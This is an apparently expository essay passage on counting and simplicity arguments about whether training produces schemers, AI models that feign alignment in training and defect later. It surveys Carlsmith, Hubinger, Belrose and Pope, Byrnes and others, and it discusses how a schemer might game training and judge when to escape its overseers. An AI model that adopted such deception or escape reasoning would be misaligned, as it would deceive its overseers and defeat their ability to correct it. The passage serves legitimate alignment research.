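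Critics answered much of this. Carlsmith says that he bought a flight to New York because he wanted to go there, and that his explicit representation of this goal explains what he did. He thinks that if AI systems are as goal-directed as that, reductionism doesn't remove the worry. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a loose sense. David Mathers, a commenter on the same post, noted that a representation in the frog's brain can be real even if there is no fact about whether it stands for flies or dots. One reader answered the claim that selection only has to produce good behaviour in likely situations by citing birth rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution shaped human behaviour for the ancestral environment, and people now live in a different one.

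I think that last reply is the most damaging. Even if reductionism makes it pointless to ask what a model "really" wants, we can still ask what it will do in situations unlike its training, and a schemer is by definition a model that behaves differently there.

### Counting the spare bits

Hubinger replied that the parody gets the mathematics wrong, and he used a puzzle to show where. Some data points lie on a line, and a learner starts with a prior over computer programs. The faulty argument is that there is only one way to implement a line, while a program that memorizes the points can give any output elsewhere, so memorizing gets more of the total probability and the learner will memorize.

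Hubinger says the mistake is claiming that there is only one way to implement a line. Many programs implement the same line, and we can keep making more by starting with the simplest one and adding comments or other junk that has no effect. All of these versions belong in the count.

Another commenter explained the point by treating a network as a computer file, and the addition example shows how much difference it makes. Take a file of $N$ bits, where $N$ is 1.6 billion (200 megabytes). It could hold a full table of answers, which takes up about 179 megabytes at roughly 14.3 bits per answer. For a perfect training score, 992 entries have to be right, and this fixes about 14,200 bits. The rest can be anything. Alternatively the file could hold a program that adds. If the program is 1,000 bits long (an invented figure), the other bits can all be comments. Then

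$$\frac{\text{files that add}}{\text{files that memorize}} \approx \frac{2^{N-1{,}000}}{2^{N-14{,}200}} = 2^{13{,}200}$$

Almost every *function* that fits the training data is useless on new sums, but the files that add vastly outnumber the files that look answers up. The first count gives equal weight to each function, and the second gives equal weight to each file.

For a neural network, the counterpart of a file is a parameterization, one setting of the weights. If simple functions have many more parameterizations than complicated ones, counting parameterizations predicts that networks generalize.

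### Only one saint?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of the post, said that the draft also argued that the parody fails because it counts functions when it should count parameterizations. Hubinger was much happier with that version. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and said the counting arguments he likes had always been about parameterizations.

Turner asked how that could be true when Hubinger also said that there is "only one saint", the model that stands for Christ in his talk. Many weight settings compute the same function, so there are many saints if you count weight settings. Turner added that, by Hubinger's account, nobody understands parameterizations well enough to count them.

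Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk. He said that in practice he uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs. He also repeated that he would be happy to count over the actual weight space, but that we don't understand it well enough.

Turner wasn't satisfied, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he writes that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, accounting for all the architecture's symmetries. He cites some evidence that a function's share of this space approximates the probability that SGD produces it. If Hubinger's arguments are really about a prior over abstract programs, Turner considers them even weaker than a count of functions, which at least relates to neural networks. A commenter on Turner's post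 objected that the people usually associated with counting arguments, such as Hubinger, don't endorse the count of functions that Turner refutes.

The parody doesn't refute arguments based on counting weight settings, but Hubinger's comparison of one Christ with many Pascals isn't a count of weight settings, and nobody in the exchange offered one.

One of the original post's two authors rejected even the repaired version. On this view, indifference is a bad guide whatever we apply it to, and a correct calculation would use the probability distribution from which engineers draw a network's initial weights. That calculation would no longer be a counting argument, and part of its prior would be a setting that the designers choose.

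Turner thinks it implausible that pre-training followed by light training on human feedback would produce a schemer, but he says he isn't discussing setups in which people train an AI to be agentic and autonomous.

### Aardvark, abacus, helpfulness

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are two versions of the same argument. The counting version is that a list of possible goals, starting with aardvark and abacus, is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness. The simplicity version is that the words "the goal is" make a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". In Byrnes's picture, a model built to the shorter specification takes as its goal whatever happens to be in memory after the word "is".

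The two sides agree because a count can be converted into bits, as Hubinger did with his count of Christs and Pascals. If "helpfulness" takes 20 bits to write, leaving it out frees 20 bits, which can be filled in about a million ways.

Byrnes concludes that neither argument predicts overfitting. The file example shows why his count comes out differently for schemers than for memorizers. A memorizing file loses the count because it has to store the training answers, which takes 14,200 bits. Byrnes assumes that a schemer doesn't have to store anything like that, because a capable model with any goal can work out that it should give the right answers during training. The schemer's good behaviour comes from general reasoning ability, which a useful non-schemer also needs.

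This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model is already capable of deception and long-term planning. Byrnes grants that most networks aren't, and that a count would be evidence against these abilities. But he is asking about powerful systems, so he takes the abilities as given. He also agrees that if situationally aware scheming isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence for doom.

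The other is that the model has a place where almost any content would work as a goal. Unlike spare bits in a comment, which do nothing, spare bits after "the goal is" have to steer a planner general enough to pursue whatever goal they specify. Belrose and Pope think SGD has little reason to build such a goal slot.

Byrnes also distinguishes a prior that depends only on a program's length from a speed prior, which also penalizes running time. A speed prior counts against deception because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. He accepts that this is evidence against scheming, though he says it might be tiny.

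### What counting adds

Byrnes was answering Zack M. Davis, whose review had praised the central point of Belrose and Pope's post and asked what a correct counting argument would look like. After reading the reply, Davis cut his rating from +9 to +1. He said he had been tacitly assuming that networks behave more as a speed prior would predict.

But Davis also asked what counting adds once we weight goals by their simplicity, a question that Byrnes's equivalence makes more pressing. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, but it fails when we estimate the probability of heads for a coin that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are far from the true probability, yet we can be about 95% confident that it lies within 0.03 of 0.6.

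Another participant replied that we can weight the items by their probability when we count them, and that nobody serious had meant to count without a measure. The claim is then that under every reasonable measure, most of the goals that fit the training data are ones we wouldn't want.

Davis thought this still proved too much. He cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent played a video game with a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have matched those episodes. Davis made a similar point about language models, which can follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training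 was in English.

Byrnes replies that the game-playing agent couldn't scheme. It couldn't reason that it should collect coins now to get something else later, so its training data could rule out wrong goals, which training data can't do with a schemer. The coin experiment is good evidence about ordinary misgeneralization but weak evidence about scheming.

Davis is right about the word, though. Once we have chosen a measure, "there are more schemers" is shorthand for "schemers have more total probability", and the reason for that has to come from the measure.

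### Bob goes golfing

Carlsmith's own reply, posted the day after the essay appeared in February 2024, extends his restaurant analogy. Bob's town now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that's all we know, Carlsmith thinks we should give a hefty probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food. Then we learn that the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that Bob spent some leisure time the week before golfing, although a count would have favoured the cinema. Carlsmith isn't sure that this should change our estimate about the Chinese food much.

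To test this, suppose we give equal odds to two theories of how Bob chooses: he picks a venue at random from all the venues, or he picks a category at random first. Before we take the golf into account, the chance that he ate Chinese food is about 62%. Golf had a 9% chance under the first theory and a 33% chance under the second, so it makes the second more likely and lowers the chance of Chinese food to about 46%. That is a real drop, but Chinese food remains a serious possibility.

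Overfitting is a more extreme case than golf. If SGD chose evenly among functions, networks would almost never generalize. Real networks do generalize, which rules that theory out completely. In Bob's case, ruling out the first theory would leave the chance of Chinese food at one in three. The parody refutes the strict argument if its count is over functions, but it leaves the hazy argument with less support and no particular probability.

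Belrose and Pope could instead say that the absence of overfitting shows that SGD disfavours schemers, just as we would learn something about Bob if we saw him cross another city to find a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith finds this argument more interesting, but it requires a property that SGD favours and that generalizing networks have but schemers lack. He considers a few candidates. SGD might favour models that behave the same way in training and testing, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. It might favour "natural" models, but it isn't clear that schemers are unnatural. The most obvious candidate is simplicity, but Carlsmith worries that schemers might be simpler.

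Belrose and Pope offer evidence of this kind, including a bias in networks towards functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. Carlsmith would rather they developed it. He says good evidence about what SGD favours can quickly outweigh what a count suggests, and he is happy to give counting arguments less attention. He also points out that two other arguments for scheming in his report depend on the path SGD takes through the space of models, and that Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't address them.

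### Who made networks generalize

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way humans want, since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the post in October 2024, noticed that they had switched from discussing SGD to discussing deep learning. He suspects that ChatGPT generalizes because of many years of research into regularization, techniques that discourage overfitting. The earliest networks probably overfit by default. With similar years of effort, he says, we might learn to train networks that don't scheme, but the first networks large enough to scheme might do so by default.

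Another commenter argued similarly that solving a problem through hard work doesn't prove that we shouldn't have expected it. A third described how engineers see a model generalize badly, guess that the data were too narrow in some respect, collect more varied data and try again. The resulting network seems to share our sense of what is natural, but the engineers have learned to predict its biases and work around them.

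Belrose and Pope's side replied that networks generalize as we want partly because people designed the architectures to be good, partly because human brains work on similar principles, and partly because models and people share a world. A critic of the first reason argued that people design architectures to be good by particular measures, such as the loss on held-out examples, and that a schemer can do well on all of them.

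The analogy between overfitting and scheming has a serious gap. When a method overfits, the held-out score drops, so researchers can spot the problem and discard the method. Over decades they have in effect selected training methods for generalization, so some of the bias that defeats the parody came from the designers, even though the loss has no term for it. Held-out tests do not reveal a model that behaves well on every test because it expects to be tested.

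Designers' choices don't explain all of this bias, however. In Goldstein's experiment, SGD found the network that generalized among many nearby ones that didn't, without any added term to steer it there. How much of the bias comes from deliberate choices is an empirical question, and the commenters offered a plausible history but no measurements.

### Possible minds and reachable minds

Later critics have applied the objection to broader arguments for AI catastrophe. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments to a creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because almost all possible proteins do nothing. Mutation is random, but selection keeps what works, and proteins that work tend to resemble other proteins that work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get from one to the other without searching through all possible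 proteins.

Gyges finds the same mistake at the centre of the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He quotes an invitation to consider all the minds that a trillion bits could specify. Developers start from existing systems and mostly human-produced data and move in fairly small steps, rather than drawing from that space. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is safe, and he accepts that incautious developers could still cause a disaster.

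This argument works well against anyone who infers doom from the size of mind space. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who counts only models that already score well in training. If developers can reach a schemer at all, they might reach it in small steps, and the difficulty is that it would resemble a well-behaved model in training.

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong restated the case through Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The word "random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is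 chosen. The post compares a count of goals to a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

One reader answered that this moves the problem up a level, because there may be many ways to describe the space of minds, but minds that value human happiness take up little room in almost all of them. The reader imagined every possible setting of the weights in a gigantic network. Some would give a superintelligence, but only an extremely small share of those would be friendly to people unless we added very specific information to the distribution.

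The post's author replied with an analogy to evolution. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. We don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably, so we can infer little from the share of possible systems with that property until someone specifies the process.

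By the end, the author's and the reader's views were fairly close. The author accepted that counting should give some evidence, but less the more the count differs from how developers actually train these systems. The reader, using figures he described as the first that came to mind, put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at something like 1 in $10^{9999}$. But he thought pre-training might raise it to around 20% and later training to perhaps 50%, and said that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds.

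## The simplicity argument: whether a schemer's goal is cheaper to encode

The simplicity argument starts from the idea that if some goals are easier for a network to encode, and training favours those goals, then which goal is easiest may matter more than how many goals there are. A non-schemer scores well only if its goal stays close to what training rewards, which may be complicated. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, so its goal can be very simple. If SGD is biased toward simpler models among those that perform equally well, it will therefore tend to produce a schemer.

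The simplicity argument works even if only one schemer is possible. If that schemer's description is 20 bits shorter than the simplest non-schemer's, a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is description length in bits, makes the schemer about a million times as probable as that non-schemer.

The argument also assumes that we can ignore the route training takes and compare only the finished models. Hubinger calls this low path dependence, and in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he leans slightly towards thinking that training has it. One of his reasons is "grokking", in which a network trains on an arithmetic task for a long time without learning anything general and then learns the exact algorithm.

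### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague", and he separates three meanings.

- *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program we would get by rewriting what the network does in a language such as Python. Hubinger mostly uses this meaning. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.
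- *Parameter simplicity* is, roughly, how few weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.
- *Trivial simplicity* is just high prior probability.

Re-writing simplicity assumes that the network implements an algorithm more abstract than its own weights. Otherwise the Python program would be a copy of the network. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a short program that is still running might eventually print the right output, and no method can always tell whether it will. So in practice people compare goals by guessing how long the code would be.

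Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and because weights are a resource SGD actually has available. He leaves open exactly how to count them.

To explain trivial simplicity, he returns to the town with 1,000 people and one murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. If we call the first hypothesis simpler because it takes fewer bits, then "simpler hypotheses are more likely" is true by definition. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some *independent* standard are more likely.

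Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint. If a language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "short" means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about which goals sound simple to judge which have short descriptions. Anyone arguing from simplicity to scheming therefore has to measure simplicity in one of the other two ways and show that SGD is biased toward models that are simple in that way.

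### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Philosophers have examined this problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length.

A standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined something as "grue" if it is green and has been observed, or is blue and has not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis in a language with a basic word for green, but "all emeralds are grue" is shorter in a language with a basic word for grue. A learner that uses the second language and prefers short hypotheses will expect the next emerald to be blue.

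There is a limit to how far two languages can disagree. If $U$ and $V$ are both general-purpose languages, each can run a translator for the other, so for every output $x$

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

where $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. People often ignore the constant because it becomes negligible for very long outputs. Carlsmith doubts that we can always do this. If a translator takes 1,000 bits (an invented figure) and one goal is 50 bits shorter than another in $U$, the second goal could still be much shorter in $V$.

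Defenders of Solomonoff induction also point out that learners who start with different languages will almost surely come to agree as they see more data. But a training saint and a schemer behave alike on the training data, so we can't use more data of the same kind to learn which language gave the right odds between them.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. Every learning method, including deep neural networks, also needs restrictive assumptions. So we learn very little about goals from the claim that SGD prefers simple models until someone specifies which models count as simple.

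The same problem came up in the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, the May 2026 post about Bertrand's paradox. A reader imagined filling an ideal agent's goal slot with a random string of bits, with shorter strings more probable, and would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the agent wouldn't want to spend its time building catgirls. The author suspected that no single way of encoding goals is privileged, which would leave the odds undefined, but admitted that some encodings look weirder than others.

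Carlsmith describes a view he calls simplicity realism, on which simplicity is objective and the various measures all track it imperfectly. His impression is that different measures often agree, which gives the view some support, though he doesn't want to assume it. Parameter simplicity avoids the choice of a programming language, but a network's architecture plays a similar role because it affects how many weights a given computation takes.

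### World model, optimizer, goal

Hubinger needs a way to compare whole models, so he imagines that each one has three parts: a world model, which holds what it knows; an optimization procedure, which works out how to achieve things; and a goal. The length of the model is then roughly

$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimizer}) + K(\text{goal})$$

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are so varied and difficult that every successful model must understand the world and plan well. The first two terms are then about the same for all the models, so only the goal makes a difference. He doesn't claim that real models will look like this, but he expects the conclusions to generalize.

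Hubinger then compares the simplest goal in each of his three classes. A model like Christ has to contain the whole training objective. A model like Luther only needs a pointer to it, but the pointer has to be accurate. Hubinger's example is a duckling that identifies its mother as the first thing it sees. This rule is short, but it fails if a human raised the duckling, and a rule that always picks out the mother is longer. A model like Pascal needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps one about paperclips or stamps.

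As the designers' objective gets more complicated, the first two models take more information to encode, while the Pascal model takes the same amount. Hubinger concludes that for a complicated enough objective, the deceptive model is the simplest.

The conclusion depends on the training objective being complicated. Carlsmith says people who discuss scheming often have in mind something like "act in accordance with human values", but the specified goal might just be to get gold coins on the episode. A schemer's goal of getting gold coins forever would be only slightly simpler. Hubinger thinks pre-training on text is less likely to produce schemers, partly because "predict the next word" is a simple objective. In later work, he and his co-authors call its complexity "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals". Carlsmith is confused about why predicting the next word should be much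 simpler than getting reward on the episode.

One person at Hubinger's talk objected that a deceptive model must be *more* complex, because it needs both its own goal and a model of the training objective. Hubinger replied by distinguishing a network's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, from its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. The deceptive model uses its knowledge of the world to work out what the designers want each time it needs to, and acts on the answer, rather than storing the training objective in its weights as a goal. This takes more computation but doesn't make the model's description longer.

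The reply works if the model already needs that knowledge and planning ability for other reasons, which Hubinger assumes. Carlsmith is less sure, because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to defect, and a network might need extra weights for that. This is more likely if its goals, habits and reasoning are mixed together instead of stored in three separate parts.

Mixed goals could also help non-schemers perform their tasks better. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it to buy paperclips with the money paid at the end. Carlsmith would bet on the first being the better stacker, because someone who loves the work develops tastes and rules of thumb that improve it. In Hubinger's picture, the two would share the same planner and differ only in what they want,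 so this advantage disappears. Carlsmith considers the argument speculative and puts little weight on it.

### What it costs to represent honesty

Suppose Hubinger's picture is right and the designers want a model that follows instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way. How much shorter could the goal's encoding be if SGD gave the model a simpler goal?

Carlsmith estimates an upper limit from what language models already know. Take a model with a trillion parameters and assume that it uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, to represent concepts as complex as honesty. It probably knows at least 10,000 such concepts, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. Then the average concept costs at most

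$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^4} = 10^6 \text{ parameters}$$

If the simplest schemer-like goal takes just one parameter to encode, it saves at most 999,999 parameters compared with honesty, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is conservative, though strictly speaking, it limits only the average number of parameters per concept, and honesty could take more than the average.

His more important objection is that a schemer's goal doesn't gain even this much simplicity, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to reliably pass for an honest model. All the models already have the concept, so what matters is how much *extra* complexity it takes to turn a concept the model has into a goal.

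Carlsmith suspects that this added complexity is extremely small. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic that values imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may well be the more complicated concept, but once you understand both, it isn't clear that wanting wabi-sabi takes up more of your brain than wanting pleasure.

### Fifty bits to point at a goal

The simplicity argument might still work if goals are encoded as pointers, an idea from Hubinger. If the goal slot contains only an instruction like "go for *that*", which refers to a concept in the world model, a complicated concept doesn't obviously need a longer pointer than a simple one. But pointers could differ in length for other reasons, and a schemer, which has more possible goals, might then have one with a shorter pointer.

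Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary numbered database of concepts. If the specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward on the episode is at 35,364, the first address takes 14 binary digits to write and the second takes 16. If any of the first 100 concepts could serve as a schemer's goal, its address takes 7 digits or fewer. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make a simplicity argument based only on the finished models, as long as we don't take the database too seriously.

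He also estimates an upper limit on the saving. Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion. We could give each one its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the pointer to the simplest non-schemer goal that gets full reward is of roughly average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

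However, whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how simplicity affects which model SGD picks. If simplicity matters because it leaves spare parameters for other things, 50 of them barely help. But if SGD picks each model with a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer $2^{50}$ times as likely. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger has something like the second case in mind, but says he won't take it for granted.

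So Carlsmith's estimate doesn't refute Hubinger's argument on Hubinger's own assumptions, but it does show roughly how much extra selection would fix the problem. His 50 bits is much closer to the 10 that Hubinger considers manageable than to the 10,000 that worry him.

### Maximizing hydrogen

Carlsmith also points out that if SGD selects very hard for simple goals, and the path training takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal. That goal needn't have any connection to the training. If the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands physics is "maximize hydrogen", then a model that spent all of training collecting gold coins should end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up.

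Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and it doesn't match the usual stories about schemers. In those stories, the model develops a long-term goal that grew out of its training, such as getting gold things forever or following its curiosity forever.

A defender of the simplicity argument could say that training makes the concepts it uses simpler for the model. "Threat" seems simpler to people than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered much more to our ancestors. In that case, the specified goal and reward on the episode should also get simpler, since training constantly involves them. A schemer's goal could still be simpler than either, but its advantage would be less certain.

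Steven Byrnes finds the prediction less strange. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he considers a training process that picks the simplest possible goal, which he guesses might be something like "blackness". He uses this example to show that such a goal would obviously be badly misaligned. The hydrogen case is therefore a reason to doubt that real training has a simplicity bias that is so strong and depends so little on what the model was trained on, but it isn't a reason to think such a bias would be safe.

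A strong simplicity bias would also make it harder for a schemer to protect its goal by gaming training. If a model's goal is fairly simple but not as simple as possible, and SGD will keep simplifying it, behaving well in training won't preserve it. Hubinger suggested in discussion that the model might still reason that it should be the sort of model that plays along, since there is some chance that the inductive biases favour it. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

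It is also unclear why SGD would favor simple *goals* at all. A common explanation for SGD's success is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that favors simple patterns often gets them right. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no correct goals for a simple guess to match. Carlsmith compares SGD here to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, because simple theories tend to be right about other things.

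### The time it takes to scheme

A schemer may have a simpler goal, but it has to think more. Carlsmith thinks it would be fairly easy for an advanced model to notice that gaming its training is a good strategy, but harder for it to check whether the time has come to escape. He compares the model to someone in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into committing crimes and control much of the information they receive. A model that checks too little may walk into a trap or miss its chance, while checking too much leaves less thought for the task and lowers its score.

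A schemer might save time by working out just once that it should do well in training, then storing that conclusion. But a stored conclusion takes up weights, much as a goal does. Carlsmith adds that SGD might then keep the conclusion, since it produces the good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

Lying takes effort too. An innocent person can describe the night of a murder from memory, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. But people often deceive each other successfully, and an adult can easily fool children in a game of bluffing. Much of the intuition that scheming takes little effort comes from imagining that models will be as far ahead of their overseers as adults are of children.

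Carlsmith roughly estimates that deciding to game training uses about 0.1% of a network's sequential computation, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. The first share is a thousand times larger, so he concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more. But one is a share of computation and the other a share of parameters, and nobody has established how to convert one into the other. Carlsmith also notes that the comparison may not hold for models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or that can remember the decision instead of making it again each time.

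*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists a related objection, that training which strongly favours fast models might eliminate deception, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the intended goal and its own while it does the task. The reply is that with large enough models and varied enough tasks, preferences for speed and simplicity should both select for meta-learners, models that have learned general ways of learning. If so, penalizing slow models wouldn't necessarily remove the general abilities that scheming draws on.

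Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed counts against deceptive models, and calls this "some real hope". But he doubts that designers can make much use of it, because a strong preference for speed seems to produce worse models. His evidence is that, among language models of different sizes trained to translate, the smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly had the worst loss on new data. He takes this to mean that simple explanations suit real-world data better than fast ones, so developers who want models that generalize will move away from speed.

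Hubinger uses the number of parameters to measure speed, while Carlsmith uses it to measure simplicity. The two counts differ slightly, since Hubinger varies the size of the whole network and Carlsmith has in mind the weights that one algorithm uses inside it. Still, it is hard to conclude from a result about small networks that simplicity is good and speed is bad, because small size could be a measure of either.

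Designers may need only a mild preference for speed if the extra time scheming takes far outweighs the complexity it saves. Hubinger also considers penalizing the average time a model takes across inputs, instead of the maximum. He guesses that such a model wouldn't deceive on easy inputs, but might still deceive on hard ones that already require a lot of reasoning.

### Known biases, and a parody

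Belrose and Pope think that what we know about neural networks counts against schemers. They give two main reasons:

- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, and a shallow network would struggle with the long series of if-then steps that a schemer seems to need.
- Networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it could escape.

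The first reason is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can spread a long argument over many passes through the network. The second looks stronger, but useful models already have to respond to small changes in their input, such as an added "not" that reverses an instruction. These biases may make scheming harder to learn, but Belrose and Pope mention them only briefly and don't estimate how much harder.

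Belrose and Pope also object that the idea of scheming seems to come from speculation about Solomonoff induction. The speculation is that a search for the shortest program that produces some data might find one that simulates a simple universe where intelligent beings evolve, realize what is happening, and output the right data as part of a plan to break out. Belrose and Pope say neural networks look nothing like this. Carlsmith also doubts that such arguments deserve much weight, and his own version of the simplicity argument doesn't use them.

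Their last objection is another parody. A network that overfits can do something very simple on unseen inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes has to do something complicated. So the overfitting network is simpler, and SGD should usually produce it. Since SGD usually doesn't, they say we should reject this form of argument.

Carlsmith replied in a comment that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function everywhere else. The addition example from the previous section supports this. A program that gives the right answer to the 992 training problems and "0" to all others has a very simple rule for new problems, but it also has to store a table of about 14,200 bits, which the parody doesn't count. A program that adds can be much shorter.

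A schemer also behaves one way in training and another way later, so it might have similar hidden complexity. If one unchanging goal is enough for it to work out when to switch, as Byrnes assumes, the parody doesn't undermine the argument for scheming. But if a network needs special machinery to decide when to switch, the schemer has to encode something like the table.

### How close the tie has to be

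Hubinger illustrates inductive bias with a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. If we then swap the colours, it could classify the objects by shape or by colour. He says networks always use colour. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so simplicity can determine which one the network learns.

The argument for scheming needs a similar tie in reward, and it needs the tie to be very close. In the Bayesian picture, suppose a schemer's description is $\Delta K$ bits shorter than a training saint's, but the schemer fits each of $n$ training examples slightly worse, by an average of $\delta$ bits. Then

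$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid D)}{P(\text{saint} \mid D)} = \Delta K - n\delta$$

If $\Delta K$ is 50 bits, Carlsmith's limit, and the schemer gives each correct answer a probability that is lower by one part in a thousand, then $\delta$ is about 0.00144 and the schemer's advantage is gone after roughly 35,000 examples. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and SGD doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule. But a disadvantage in fit grows with every example, while the advantage from simplicity is fixed.

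A schemer's extra reasoning might not put it at a disadvantage if the training tasks leave it enough time to still get full reward. Carlsmith calls this slack. But he points out that when there is a lot of slack, SGD may also be insensitive to a tiny saving in parameters.

The designers' choice of training tasks also determines which models tie for the highest reward. In the video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the goal "go right" earned full reward until the researchers moved the coin, and that goal may be as simple as any a schemer could have. Varying the coin's position during training rules it out. The remaining non-schemers must have the coin or the reward as their goal, while a schemer's goal can still be whatever is simplest. Better training tasks therefore remove the simple non-schemers first and leave schemers competing with models whose goals are more complicated.

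## Simplicity as a term in the objective or as a separate preference

A schemer whose goal takes 50 fewer parameters than other models' goals could be selected in training for two reasons. It could use the spare parameters to do the task better and get slightly more reward. Or it could get the same reward as the other models, and SGD could favour it because it is simpler. Carlsmith calls the first explanation the "contributors to reward" frame and the second the "extra criteria" frame.

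In the first frame, SGD selects for high reward alone, so simplicity matters only as far as it helps a model get reward. In the second, SGD also selects for simplicity independently of reward, which makes simplicity an inductive bias.

### Two reasons to expect simple models

In the first frame, the simpler schemer gets more reward, whereas the usual simplicity argument for scheming starts from a tie in reward. Apart from noise and slack in training, someone who knew every model's reward could predict which one training would select without knowing anything about inductive bias. Carlsmith likes that this frame relies on something we know SGD selects for. The frame also lets us compare simplicity and speed in terms of reward, since a schemer gains some reward by saving parameters and loses some through its extra reasoning.

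Carlsmith finds the saving in parameters the most compelling reason to think that simplicity matters at all. But it is a weak argument for schemers, because they save so few. He notes that the savings might matter more early in training, when a model is weak and SGD has shaped few of its parameters into anything useful. But a weak model would also find it harder to spare the computation for scheming, and he doesn't think early training clearly favors either side.

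If simplicity is a separate preference, a tiny saving can become a large advantage, but we still need to work out what the extra criteria are and how much weight SGD gives them. If the weight is large enough, SGD could even select a model with a worse training score, much as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory that fits the data slightly less well.

Epoch-wise double descent may be an example of extra criteria at work. When a network of fixed size is trained, its training error can reach zero while its error on new data is still high. With further training, the error on new data falls again. Training error can't explain this improvement, so one diagnosis, which Carlsmith mentions, is that SGD's inductive biases have had more time to act. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a classifier that makes no mistakes can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so the loss may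 still have been driving the changes in the network.

The frames also lead to different remedies. Designers who think only reward matters would look for tasks on which schemers score worse. Designers who think training also selects for other criteria, such as simplicity, could try to change those criteria too.

### Highest reward or best bias

Carlsmith reports that Evan Hubinger, in a discussion with him, argued that the two frames are dual perspectives on one question, "at least if you get the constants right". We can ask which model gets the highest reward with the inductive biases held fixed, or which model does best on the inductive biases with the loss held fixed.

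Four invented models show when this is true. A lower loss is better, and fewer bits means a simpler model.

| Model | Loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0.010 | 40 |
| C | 0.050 | 35 |
| D | 0.008 | 50 |

No model here is both shorter and lower in loss than another. A has the lowest loss but is the longest, C is the shortest but has the highest loss, and B and D are in between.

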